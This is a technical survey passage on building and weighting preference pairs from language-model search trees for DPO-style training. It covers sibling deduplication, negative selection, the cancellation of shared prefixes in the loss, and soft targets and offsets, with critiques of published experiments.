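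Near-duplicates are a separate problem, because a language model often writes the same step twice with different formatting. If the copies get different scores by luck, a pair made from them contains only noise, and near-identical siblings can also harm training. When building sibling pairs for their reward model, Yazdani and colleagues first remove steps at each state that have the same text after normalisation. They then rank the rest by node value and pair up to four from the top with up to four from the bottom, ignoring ties. Liu and colleagues remove duplicates earlier, during the search, by merging siblings whose BLEU-4 score, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, is above 0.7. Merging early also avoids running rollouts on copies.

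Without a cap on pairs, questions with large trees would dominate the training data. Yazdani and colleagues keep at most eight pairs per tree. Their search gives each state up to three children, so a full tree four messages deep would contain 40 branching states and 120 sibling pairs. Li and colleagues stop at five pairs, and Liu and colleagues also set a maximum per question.

| Rule | Pairs from A, B and C |
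|---|---|
| Selected path against its siblings (Zhang and colleagues), path through A | A over B, A over C |
| The same rule, path through B | B over A, B over C |
| Highest against lowest (Xie and colleagues) | A over C |
| Minimum gap of 0.3 (Liu and colleagues) | A over C |
| Repeated failure (Li and colleagues) | None |
| Top against bottom, without duplicates (Yazdani and colleagues) | A over C, possibly one more with B |

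The last row is uncertain because the published procedure does not specify whether the middle of three siblings belongs to the top or the bottom. The rules differ mostly in how they treat B. Including B uses more of the search and gives more pairs, but more of those pairs may be in the wrong order.

### When a checker labels the steps

In some tasks, a program can judge a step without any rollouts. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean returns an error when a tactic, a command that transforms the current proof state, does not apply. Pairing a valid tactic with an invalid one from the same proof state would take very little computation. However, the label means only that the chosen tactic is valid, and a valid tactic may not help complete the proof.

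Verma describes a comparable method for web agents, which also works without a search tree. A checker marks every action in a set of recorded attempts as a pass or a fail. For example, if the goal specifies high priority and the agent sets the field to low, that action fails. A program then groups the actions by web address, a fingerprint of the page's contents, and goal. Within each group, it pairs every passing action, as the chosen step, with every failing action, as the rejected step. Two actions from separate attempts can be siblings because the agent faced the same page with the same goal.

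If a page includes a clock or a changing advertisement, its fingerprint may never match between two visits. Two matching pages can also have different histories, since an earlier action may have changed something that the page does not show. Verma's training prompt contains only the screenshot, the page contents and the goal, so both actions still follow the same text when the loss is computed. The program sets no limit on pairs, so a page with ten passes and ten failures gives 100 of them, and pairs from common pages such as a login screen could outnumber the rest.

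A checker and a node value can rank the same two steps differently. In the earlier example, where the policy usually repairs the slip in A, rollouts favour A over the correct step C, but an accurate checker would favour C. For an agent that acts on real accounts, the checker's label is often better, because later steps cannot always undo a wrong submission. However, the checker's mistakes go directly into the pairs, while a single misleading rollout is averaged with many others.

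### Testing the selected-path rule

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule in 2024 on the two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. The seven test sets covered question answering (Bamboogle, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA), fact checking (FEVER, FEVEROUS and VitaminC) and arithmetic (SVAMP). At each state the model wrote ten candidate steps and the search kept the best five. Because the model itself rated the steps, the method used no reference answers, and a selected path could end in a wrong answer and still supply every chosen step.

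The method needed only about 200 questions to produce 6,531 pairs, or about 33 per question. A single selected path of three or four steps, with nine rejected siblings at each step, would produce about that many. Zhang and colleagues trained small add-on weights (LoRA) with $\beta=0.1$ and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Preference training raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, and by as much as 9.7, over the untrained models writing a single chain of reasoning. It also beat a stronger baseline, ordinary fine-tuning on the selected paths, by an average of 2.7 points. That baseline uses the same search but ignores the rejected steps.

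| Model | Tree-of-thought search | Fine-tuning on selected paths | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.1 | 38.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8 | 45.8 | 49.1 |

The figures are average accuracies in per cent over the seven sets. The largest gain over fine-tuning was 10.3 points, for Mistral 7B on SVAMP. Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy there from about 65 per cent to 59, and preference training raised it to 69.3. On FEVER the same model did slightly better with fine-tuning (60.2 per cent) than with preference training (59.9).

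To check that the rejected steps were responsible for the gain, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of chosen steps that had a rejected partner. They used DPO for the steps with a partner and fine-tuning for the others. Accuracy rose steadily as the share grew from 0 to 100%. This trend is better evidence for the value of rejected steps than the main comparison, which shows only a difference between two methods.

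Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of picking the negatives: rejecting only the lowest-scoring sibling, every sibling that scored below the chosen step, or every sibling off the selected path. With the same number of training examples for each, the results were nearly the same. They adopted the third rule because it yields the most pairs from a given tree, an advantage the comparison had removed by using equal numbers of examples.

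The main test was too small to distinguish between the rules. It used Llama 2 7B on Bamboogle, where the published scores move in steps of 0.8 points, which suggests a set of 125 questions. At 32 per cent accuracy, the standard error for that many questions is 4.2 points. The advantage of preference training over fine-tuning in this setting was only 1.6 points, or two questions. Charts for the other models and datasets add some support because they show broadly the same pattern, but they could still have missed a difference of a point or two between the rules.

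Tied verdicts may also have made the comparison less clear, since several siblings probably often shared the lowest score. Rules that depend on the scores might differ more in a tree with finer node values.

The amount of data had a clearer effect. With pairs from fewer than 80 questions, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, and the gains levelled off after about 120 questions. Adding pairs from the two other question-answering sets raised the Bamboogle score from 32.0 to 35.2 per cent. That is twice the gain from using preference training instead of fine-tuning, but it amounts to only four questions on this test.

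### How bad should the rejected step be?

A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose training moved all of a rejected step's probability to the chosen step and changed nothing else. The policy's success rate would then rise by

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|s)\,\big[Q(y_w)-Q(y_l)\big].$$

Rejecting B in favour of A would add $0.4\times0.25=0.10$, and rejecting C would add $0.3\times0.50=0.15$, so C is the better negative, although the policy writes B more often. A hopeless step that the policy writes one time in a hundred would add only 0.0075. By this reasoning, a good negative is a step that is clearly worse than the chosen one and that the policy often writes.

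Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, tested how the quality of rejected answers affects training, using whole answers to mathematics problems. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct continue from partway through correct solutions, and ChatGPT marked the results from −100 to 100 with a correct solution as a guide. They then trained the same model with DPO, using correct answers as the chosen ones and taking the rejected ones from one of four bands of wrong answers, with mean marks of 7.4, 56.3, 75.4 and 86.4. Training worked best with rejected answers of middling quality. They argue that very bad answers differ too much from the chosen ones to teach the model much, and that very good ones differ too little for DPO to learn the distinction.

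That explanation is plausible, but the bands measure quality imperfectly. Marks in the lowest band had a standard deviation of 67.7, more than the 57.7 expected if marks were spread evenly over the entire scale, so the band mixed terrible answers with nearly correct ones. Wrong answers in the top band had a mean mark of 86.4, which suggests that the judge missed some errors or gave generous credit for the reasoning before them. Those answers may also have shared longer beginnings with the correct solutions, and the shared part cancels out of the loss.

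More recent evidence complicates the idea that the policy's own likely mistakes are the best ones to reject. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained student models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the stronger teacher. Each student first learned from GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems. It then went through DPO on 24,248 further problems, with a verified GPT-4o solution as the chosen answer and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. Only the source of the rejected programs varied.

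Students trained on smaller models' failures did better than students trained on their own. This held for all 18 combinations of student and smaller model on programming, and for every student size on mathematics. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 3.1 points higher on programming and 1.9 higher on mathematics when trained on failures from a 3-billion-parameter model rather than from the original version of itself. The smaller model's failures also took less computation to produce. In another test, gradually replacing the 14-billion-parameter student's own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised programming accuracy from 59.73 to 63.28 per cent.

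One of their examples, a task to return the largest number in a list, shows why a near miss may be a poor negative. A program that returns the smallest number gives a clear contrast between "largest" and "smallest". A program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero fails only on lists where every number is negative. When this program is paired with the correct one, much of what they share cancels in training, so the model learns little about finding the largest number.

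Cai and colleagues put this into a simplified, linear model of DPO. They compare a source of rejected texts with a baseline source by asking how far each text shifts the first training update along the direction that improves task performance. If $a$ is the average size of that shift and $c$ is the share of the total shift that points the wrong way, the net effect is

$$\kappa=a\,(1-2c).$$

A source beats the baseline at the start of training if $c$ is below one half. Nobody can observe $a$ and $c$ directly, so the team changed the rejected texts and measured how accuracy changed.

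Meaningless text of the same length was almost useless as a negative. For three of the four student sizes, it did about as well as further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. Real failed programs still helped when the team paired them with the wrong problems, beating meaningless text by up to 1.28 points. When the team also shuffled the code tokens, the programs still beat meaningless text by up to 0.73 points. Part of the benefit of a rejected answer therefore does not depend on its specific mistake.

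The most relevant test for tree search separated how wrong an answer is from how likely the policy is to write it. For each problem, a fixed model wrote eight failed programs, and the team selected one that the policy was unlikely to write, one that it was likely to write and one at random. They kept a problem only if the three programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Unlikely programs gave better results than likely ones for every model that wrote the failed programs. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote them, the score was 63.14 per cent with unlikely programs and 61.88 per cent with likely ones.

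This contradicts the simple calculation, in which rejecting a likely mistake helps more. That calculation assumes that training changes only the probabilities of two texts. A language model uses the same parameters for all texts, so lowering the probability of a likely mistake also affects similar texts, including good ones. This side effect could outweigh the benefit of making a frequent error less likely.

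The policy's own failures did worst as rejected answers in this study, but that doesn't make rejected siblings sampled from the policy a bad choice for search trees. Cai and colleagues compared whole answers, and their chosen answers came from a much stronger model. In a tree, the policy generates both the chosen and rejected steps, which keeps differences of style small. If the rejected step came from a smaller model, the styles would differ more, and the policy might learn to avoid the smaller model's style instead of its mistake.

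The selection test suggests that, among siblings that fail about equally often, the program could reject one to which the reference policy gives a lower probability per token. Both steps in the pair would still come from the same policy. In the running example, C is both worse and less likely than B, so C is the one to reject on both criteria if the steps have equal lengths. It remains open whether the preference for unlikely negatives holds for single steps.

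### Steps that never enter a pair

The selected-path rule uses only a small part of the tree. Zhang and colleagues' search keeps five states at each depth, and the model writes ten steps from each. If the search selects one path, only one of those five states supplies pairs, and 40 of the 50 new steps go unused. The rule trains the policy directly on states along the selected path, but not on the states it reaches after a mistake. Rules that compare siblings throughout the tree cover more of these states. Li and colleagues check every node, and Liu and colleagues let any step on a path to a correct answer be the chosen one.

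No rule based on outcomes can use a state from which every rollout fails, because all the siblings score zero. This removes many of the hardest questions. If the policy solves a question in 2 per cent of rollouts, all 28 visits in the running example would fail 57 per cent of the time. States from which every rollout succeeds give no pairs either, so the training data lean towards questions of medium difficulty for the current policy.

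Steps that the search never samples cannot be rejected. If the policy makes a certain error 5 per cent of the time, the error will be missing from 60 per cent of sets of ten siblings and from 86 per cent of sets of three. Good steps can also be missed. A fourth step, D, might succeed every time, but if the policy rarely writes it, A will probably be the chosen step.

More varied sampling helps with both problems. Zhang and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.4 on six of their seven datasets, which favours the policy's most likely wording and so tends to produce similar siblings. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and put a different random set of worked examples before each rollout. Liu and colleagues had their model begin by proposing an answer, but it mostly proposed the same option, so they replaced its proposals with options picked at random. This forced the search to explore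 arguments for answers that the model would seldom have considered. However, with more varied sampling, some of the resulting pairs concern steps that the policy would hardly ever write on its own.

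## What the loss does when two answers share a beginning

A fork in a search tree can supply three kinds of training pair. A step pair compares only the sibling steps at the fork. A continuation pair compares everything written after the fork, and a path pair compares two whole answers. A path pair contains the most text, but if the two answers start with the same steps, the DPO loss gives those steps no direct training signal.

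### How the shared steps cancel

Suppose two answers to a prompt $x$ begin with the same text $p$. The chosen answer continues with $u_w$ and the rejected answer with $u_l$. Because token probabilities multiply, the chosen answer's log-probability splits at the fork:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)=\log\pi_\theta(p|x)+\log\pi_\theta(u_w|x,p).$$

The rejected answer splits in the same way, and so do both answers under the reference policy. As before, let $\rho$ be the factor by which training has multiplied a text's probability, here given whatever precedes that text. The margin is then

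$$m=\beta\big[\log\rho(p)+\log\rho(u_w)\big]-\beta\big[\log\rho(p)+\log\rho(u_l)\big]=\beta\log\rho(u_w)-\beta\log\rho(u_l).$$

The terms for the shared beginning $p$ cancel in the margin, so they contribute nothing to the loss or its gradient. The loss is exactly that of the two continuations with $p$ moved into the prompt. In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two short calculations that differ only in the last token, 11 in one and 15 in the other, so only that token receives a gradient.

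In a longer example, two ten-step solutions share their first seven steps, then take either A or B as step eight. Training in this example has already doubled the joint probability of the seven shared steps, doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, with smaller changes to later steps.

| Part of the answer | $\rho$ in the chosen answer | $\rho$ in the rejected answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
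| Steps 1 to 7 (shared) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Step 8 (A or B) | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Steps 9 and 10 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Whole answer | 6 | 0.75 | 8 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is $0.1\times\ln 8\approx0.21$. If training had instead cut the probability of the shared steps to a hundredth of its original value, the ratio for those steps between the two answers would still be 1, so the margin would still be 0.21.

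The loss is working correctly here. Both answers took the same first seven steps, so the difference between their outcomes is no evidence about whether those steps were good. To learn about step three, the policy needs a comparison between that step and an alternative. Step pairs provide one wherever the search sampled siblings. With three siblings at each of the ten states, the path through A would supply 20 step pairs, two for each step.

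Path pairs can also train early steps, but only if the two answers fork early. A search that keeps only the best few states at each depth makes this less likely, because the surviving paths often descend from the same early step. By contrast, fine-tuning on five correct paths with the same beginning trains that beginning five times. Li and colleagues leave open what effect this repetition has.

The shared steps can still change as a side effect, because one set of parameters produces every step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains a model to choose among eight problem-solving strategies, argues that step pairs affect only the next step after a fixed beginning, not the choice of strategy. This is true of the terms in the loss when both siblings belong to the same strategy, but it may not be true of the trained network, or of an early fork where the siblings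 are different strategies.

As in DPO, a beginning shared by every answer cancels in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers and makes those with above-average reward more probable and the rest less probable. The amounts above and below the average add up to zero, so their effects on the shared beginning cancel. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when answers branch from one node and either succeed or fail, GRPO within the tree and DPO at that node have gradients of the same form, with different weights.

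Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length breaks the cancellation. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, does this. The shared text then contributes in proportion to

$$\log\pi_\theta(p|x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Training pushes the shared steps up if the chosen answer is shorter and down if it is longer, although the length of what follows has little to do with their quality.

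### What each kind of pair costs

| Pair | Text compared | Steps that receive a direct signal | Usual basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Step 8 | 8 | Node values of the siblings |
| Continuation | Steps 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | Outcomes of the two answers |
| Path | Steps 1 to 10 | 8 to 10 | Outcomes of the two answers |

Continuation pairs penalise sound work that follows a bad step. Suppose a rejected continuation computes 17 × 6 as 112, then adds 8 to get 120. The addition is correct, but the loss lowers the probability of both steps.

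Text that reappears after the fork doesn't cancel, because it follows different text in each answer. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, describe an extreme case where a model extracts fixed-format records from documents. A correct record and an incorrect one may differ in a single label, yet the loss also spreads its gradient over the punctuation and field names, a problem they call gradient dilution.

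*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to reduce the penalty on the good parts of rejected answers. It compares the gradient that would make each rejected token more probable with the gradient for the chosen answer and with the average gradient for all chosen answers in the data. If either match is close, penalising the token would work against the preferred behaviour, so the method gives that token a lower weight in the loss.

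A fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B was trained on about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs, which did not come from search trees. Average accuracy on 11 tests was 39.86 per cent before preference training, 41.02 after ordinary DPO and 41.99 after weighted DPO. Two tests, one of reasoning and one of programming, account for nearly three-quarters of the weighted version's net gain over ordinary DPO. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the weighted version scored 3.5 points lower.

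Weighting helped much more when a smaller $\beta$ let the policy move further from the reference policy. At $\beta=0.002$, ordinary DPO lost almost all of its accuracy, while the weighted version averaged 47.82 per cent, higher than ordinary DPO at any tested setting. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the gain doesn't come merely from penalising rejected answers less. This is good evidence that penalising sound text does harm, at least when $\beta$ is small.

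These weights would also change how the loss treats a shared beginning. The formula gives rejected tokens weights between 0.27 and 0.73, while chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. On a path pair, the net effect would therefore be to raise the probability of the shared steps, as some added fine-tuning on them would. That would help if the shared steps were good, but the pair contains no evidence that they were.

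Step pairs avoid penalising later sentences because the comparison stops at the end of the step, but their labels depend entirely on the node values. If those values rank A and B in the wrong order by chance, nothing else in the step pair corrects the mistake. In a path pair, by contrast, a checker can confirm that one answer is right and the other wrong, whatever the quality of the individual steps.

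Step-DPO is an alternative that locates the error in a failed solution instead of using node values. As Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, a person or a strong model finds the first wrong step, and the program contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation from the sound steps before it. This leaves the sound steps unpenalised, but it requires a reliable way to locate the error and more sampling from that point.

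### Step pairs against path pairs

Zhang and colleagues compared step pairs with path pairs in 2024, using Llama 2 7B. On the question-answering set Bamboogle, the common beginning made up 28 per cent of the total length of the paired answers. Training on path pairs instead of step pairs lowered accuracy by a relative 4.6 per cent. They report that training on path pairs did worse than plain fine-tuning on the selected paths.

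The published scores make that ranking doubtful. Step pairs scored 32.0 per cent. A relative fall of 4.6 per cent puts path pairs at 30.5, so they look about equal to fine-tuning, which scored 30.4. The gap between step pairs and path pairs is about 1.5 points, or two questions, well within the sampling error.

The experiment also does not show that cancellation caused the gap. The paths shared 28 per cent of their text, and the rest still received a gradient. The gap could also have arisen because path pairs penalise sound steps after the fork, or because a tree yields different numbers of step pairs and path pairs. To isolate the effect of cancellation, one could compare path pairs that fork early with those that fork late, keeping the number of pairs and the amount of text after the fork the same.

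### Tree pairs against independent answers

*A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that instead tested whether a shared beginning helps or harms compared with pairs of answers that the model wrote independently. The experiment used about 48,000 generated prompts, each with four, five or six constraints that a program can check. A prompt might ask for a graduation speech with exactly three exclamation marks, seven bold words and a one-sentence summary at the end. The number of constraints an answer meets gives a precise score without a human judge or a reward model.

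For the independent pairs, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. For the tree pairs, the team ran Monte Carlo tree search up to five levels deep, with four candidate continuations at each state and four rollouts from each candidate. They then extended pairs of siblings into full answers. Although these are path pairs, their shared beginning cancels in the loss, which makes them equivalent to continuation pairs. Node values guided the search, but the checker alone determined which full answer to prefer.

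The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set. Within each comparison, both sets had the same number of pairs and distinct prompts, and the same scores for the chosen and rejected answers. They tested the models on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, and on three harder test sets with four, five or six constraints per prompt. The main measure was the share of answers that met every constraint.

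Tree pairs gave a higher average score across the four tests in 20 of the 24 training set-ups. The advantage averaged about 0.5 points on IFEval and 1.6 points on the four-constraint test. Kim and colleagues conclude that this is too small to justify the complexity of tree search in ordinary settings.

For models trained on prompts with four or five constraints, the advantage on the four-constraint test averaged 3.2 points when the chosen answer met just one more constraint than the rejected answer, and 0.9 points when it met three more. A likely reason is that two independent answers differ in many ways unrelated to the score. When the scores are close, these differences dominate the comparison, and a shared beginning removes some of them.

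The advantage also seems to come from how the answers are paired, not from the chosen answers being better. In one set-up with four constraints per prompt, fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone gave a lower IFEval score with tree answers (73.3 per cent) than with independent ones (74.8 per cent). With the rejected answers included, DPO reached 80.0 per cent on tree pairs and 78.7 per cent on independent pairs. The model scored 71.7 per cent before this training.

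These results show that losing the training signal on shared text isn't harmful in itself. Tree pairs received a direct signal on less of each answer than pairs with no common beginning, yet training on them still worked slightly better. This doesn't contradict the test in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, which compared two ways of using the same tree.

#### How far apart the two answers should be

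The team also varied the gap between the answers while keeping the number of pairs fixed. The table gives IFEval scores, in per cent, for models trained on prompts with four constraints, where the chosen answer met all four.

| Constraints met by the rejected answer | Independent pairs | Tree pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| 3 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

Pairs with a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers gave better results, and the size of the gap mattered more than the quality of the chosen answer. Training on independent pairs in which the chosen answer met three constraints and the rejected answer met none scored 79.0, about the same as when the chosen answer met four and the rejected answer met one. In the running example, this favours pairing A with C rather than with B. But the checker's scores had no sampling noise, whereas node values do, so a wide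 gap between them is partly due to luck.

More data may make up for a small gap. In the comparison of shared beginnings, training on tree pairs with four constraints against three gave a score of 79.6, almost 4 points higher than in the table. The training sets were the same size within each comparison but not necessarily across comparisons, so this run probably used more pairs. Tree search also found many more small-gap pairs than independent sampling did.

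Mixing wide and narrow gaps gave inconsistent results. With four-constraint prompts, replacing some of the four-against-one tree pairs with narrower ones raised the IFEval score from 78.5 to 80.0. With five-constraint prompts, a similar change lowered it from 78.9 to 78.5, although scores on the two hardest tests rose by less than a point.

#### How hard the prompts should be

To test the effect of prompt difficulty, the team kept the gap fixed and used chosen answers that missed exactly one constraint. With independent pairs and a gap of three, training on prompts with four, five and six constraints gave IFEval scores of 79.7, 79.5 and 77.8 respectively. Harder training prompts usually didn't improve results on harder tests either. On the six-constraint test, the same models scored 14.3, 14.7 and 12.3.

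Tree pairs with the same gap were less sensitive to difficulty, scoring 14.4, 14.3 and 14.5 on the six-constraint test. But when the gap was two, the score fell from 15.7 to 12.8 as the training prompts went from four constraints to six. This is fairly strong evidence for training on moderately difficult prompts, though it comes from one model of 8 billion parameters and from constraints that mostly concern format. A fork in a mathematical argument may matter more than one in a speech, because a later sentence usually can't undo a wrong assumption.

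### What a step pair estimates

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action with one reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss with each token as a separate action, which lets us interpret the margin when the text stops partway through an answer.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best value attainable from state $s$, counting both future reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If token $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ and earns reward $r(s,a)$, the optimal policy satisfies

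$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is how much better the prospects are after writing it than they were before. When the tokens of a step are added up, the values at the states in between cancel. If the only reward comes with the final answer, the implicit reward of step A is $V^*(s_A)-V^*(s)$, where $s_A$ is the state after A. For two siblings, $V^*(s)$ cancels as well, and the optimal margin is

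$$m^*=V^*(s_A)-V^*(s_B).$$

A step pair estimates the difference between the prospects after A and after B. Finished answers have no future rewards, so the margin between two of them is the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues assume pairs of this kind, which start at the same state and run to the end. Step pairs stop early, so the search substitutes node values for the missing values.

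The substitute isn't exact. A node value is an average over rollouts from the current policy, whereas $V^*$ assumes that the policy will also improve at later steps. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference policy succeeds from a state with probability $q$, then

$$V^*=\beta\log\big(1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

If the success rates of A, B and C are exact and come from the reference policy, then with $\beta=0.1$ their node values of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 correspond to $V^*$ of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.86. The optimal margin of A over B is therefore 0.04, although their node values differ by 0.25. The optimal policy gives the three steps probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Treating node values as final rewards gives much more extreme probabilities of 0.896, 0.098 and 0.006. Half of the rollouts from B fail, but a policy that had also learned to finish well from B would avoid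 most of those failures.

When outcomes are only right or wrong, node value and $V^*$ rank siblings in the same order, so a binary label is unaffected. Partial credit can reverse the order. A step that always leads to a reward of 0.6 has a node value and a $V^*$ of 0.6. A step that leads to a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise has a node value of 0.1 but a $V^*$ of 0.77. Which step is better to train on depends on whether the policy can learn to find the rare good continuation.

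The token-level derivation also suggests that labels on whole answers could teach a model which parts of an answer are wrong. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in Pythia 2.8B after training it with DPO on pairs of summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards of individual tokens changed at the two false details and stayed similar for most other tokens, although no training label marked individual words.

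If this holds for reasoning, the penalty on sound sentences in continuation pairs may partly cancel out, because similar sentences also appear in chosen answers. But the evidence is a few examples from a small model, and a wrong salary is easier to spot than a wrong step in a proof. Later results from Dutulescu and colleagues suggest that the penalty does not fully cancel out, since explicitly protecting sound tokens still improved the average score.

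## Putting a graded score into a pairwise loss

A search tree records how much better one sibling is than another. Step A succeeds in three-quarters of its rollouts and step C in a quarter, and a loss can use that difference in several ways. These losses differ most in the margin at which the gradient is zero, and some have no such margin.

### Why binary labels never let the margin rest

If the label on a pair is always the same, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin $m$ widens, because its derivative, $-\sigma(-m)$, is always negative. With consistent labels on all three pairs of siblings, the loss pushes the probabilities of A, B and C towards 1, 0 and 0. This limit is the same for every value of $\beta$, so $\beta$ no longer determines how far the policy finally moves from the reference policy.

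What matters instead is when training stops. In the linearised model of DPO from Cai and colleagues, each update widens a pair's margin in proportion to $\sigma(-m)$. For a single pair trained alone in small steps, this implies

$$m+e^m=1+T.$$

Here $T$ is the amount of training, which is the total step size multiplied by $\beta^2$ and by the squared distance between the features of the two texts. A margin of 1 takes $T=2.7$, a margin of 2 takes 8.4 and a margin of 3 takes 22. The margin grows slowly, but at $\beta=0.1$ a margin of 1 means that the odds of the chosen step against the rejected one are about 22,000 times their original value, and a margin of 2 means they are 490 million times that value. Training three times as long can raise the margin from 1 to 2.

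In a real model, pairs also affect one another, and contradictory labels can stop the margin from growing. If the same two steps appear in five trees and A beats C in four of them, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. A graded label can likewise put the lowest loss at a finite margin, even with a single pair.

### Soft targets

A soft target replaces the verdict "A is better" with a probability $p$ that A is better. The loss is then a weighted average of the DPO loss for the pair and the DPO loss for the same pair reversed:

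$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m)-p$, so the margin rests at

$$m^*=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the margin rises above $m^*$, the derivative changes sign and training lowers it again. The quantity $1-p$ is the flip rate, because the loss is the same as if that share of the labels were reversed. When the margin settles at $m^*$, the odds of the chosen step have grown by a factor of $e^{m^*/\beta}$.

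Xie and colleagues set the flip rate to $N_l/(N_w+N_l)$, where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visit counts of the chosen and rejected steps. This gives a resting margin of $\ln(N_w/N_l)$. For A over C, the flip rate is $4/20=0.2$ and the resting margin is $\ln4$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A against C grow by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million.

One could instead apply the Bradley-Terry model to the node values, which gives $p=\sigma(0.75-0.25)=0.62$. The margin then settles at 0.5, and the odds grow 148-fold. Two other readings of "the probability that A is better" are just as natural. One is the probability that A's rollout is the successful one if A and C each get one new rollout and only one succeeds, which is 90 per cent. The other is the probability that the search has ranked A and C correctly, which is about 98 per cent by the earlier estimate of sampling noise.

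| Source of the soft target for A over C | $p$ | Resting margin | Growth in odds at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between node values | 0.62 | 0.50 | 148 |
| Visit counts | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 million |
| One new rollout each, ignoring ties | 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion |
| Chance that the order is right | 0.98 | 3.89 | $8\times10^{16}$ |

The targets differ so much because the value gap measures how much better A is, while the last row measures how certain it is, given the search results, that A is better at all. With enough rollouts, it could be almost certain that one step is better than another by a single percentage point. A target based on certainty would then push the margin very high for a tiny improvement.

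Visit counts mix the two quantities with others. In a long search with stable node values, a worse sibling's visit count under PUCT grows only as the square root of total visits. Running four times as many rounds therefore about doubles $N_w/N_l$. At $\beta=0.1$ this multiplies the growth in odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, although neither step has become better or worse. PUCT also visits a step more often if the policy already gives it a high probability, so the target partly repeats the policy's existing preferences.

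With small searches, the visit counts can contradict the label. Suppose a fourth step had two visits, both successful. Its node value of 1 would make it the chosen step in a pair with A, but its flip rate would be $16/18$, or 0.89. The loss would be lowest at a margin of −2.1, so training would favour A, the step marked as rejected. This may be the right outcome, since two successes are weak evidence, but then the label serves no purpose. When the counts are equal, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, however far apart the node values are. That probably happened often in Xie and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where each candidate first step got about one visit.

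One of their theorems also applies to binary labels but not to the smoothed loss they trained with. The theorem assumes parameters at which the loss is exactly zero, and under that assumption repeated training gives the best answer a probability of 1. But with a flip rate of 0.2, the smoothed loss on a pair cannot fall below 0.50.

### Offsets

A second approach shifts the margin instead of softening the label. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use

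$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}}=-\log\sigma(m-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\alpha f(g),$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two scores, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They describe the offset as a requirement that the implicit reward of the chosen text exceed that of the rejected text by at least $\Delta$. But the derivative is $-\sigma(\Delta-m)$, which is never zero, so the margin keeps growing after it has met the requirement. Their derivation explains why. It adds random noise to the two implicit rewards and maximises the probability that the chosen text wins by more than $\Delta$. A wider margin always makes that more likely.

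The offset does affect the relative size of different pairs' margins. In the linearised model, $m-\Delta$ eventually follows the same slow growth as the margin in ordinary DPO, so after equally long training, the margins of two isolated pairs differ by about as much as their offsets do. A hinge loss, $\max(0,\Delta-m)$, could make the margin stop at the offset because it is flat beyond that point.

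In their experiments, Amini and colleagues mostly set $\alpha=1$ and used the logarithm of the score gap. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so their gaps are at most 1 and the logarithm is never positive. The offset is −0.69 for A over C and −1.39 for A over B, which means that neither pair has to reach a positive margin. The effect is easier to see after rewriting the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m-\ln g)=\log\big(1+g\,e^{-m}\big).$$

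At a margin of zero, the size of the derivative is $g/(1+g)$, which is one third for A over C and one fifth for A over B. Ordinary DPO gives one half for both pairs. When the margin is large, the loss is close to $g\,e^{-m}$, the tail of the DPO loss multiplied by the gap, so a logarithmic offset works much like a weight on the pair.

Their test on film reviews used a wider scale. A sentiment classifier scored negative reviews between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. A pair with one review of each kind had a gap between 1 and 2, and so a positive offset, while a pair of the same kind had a negative offset.

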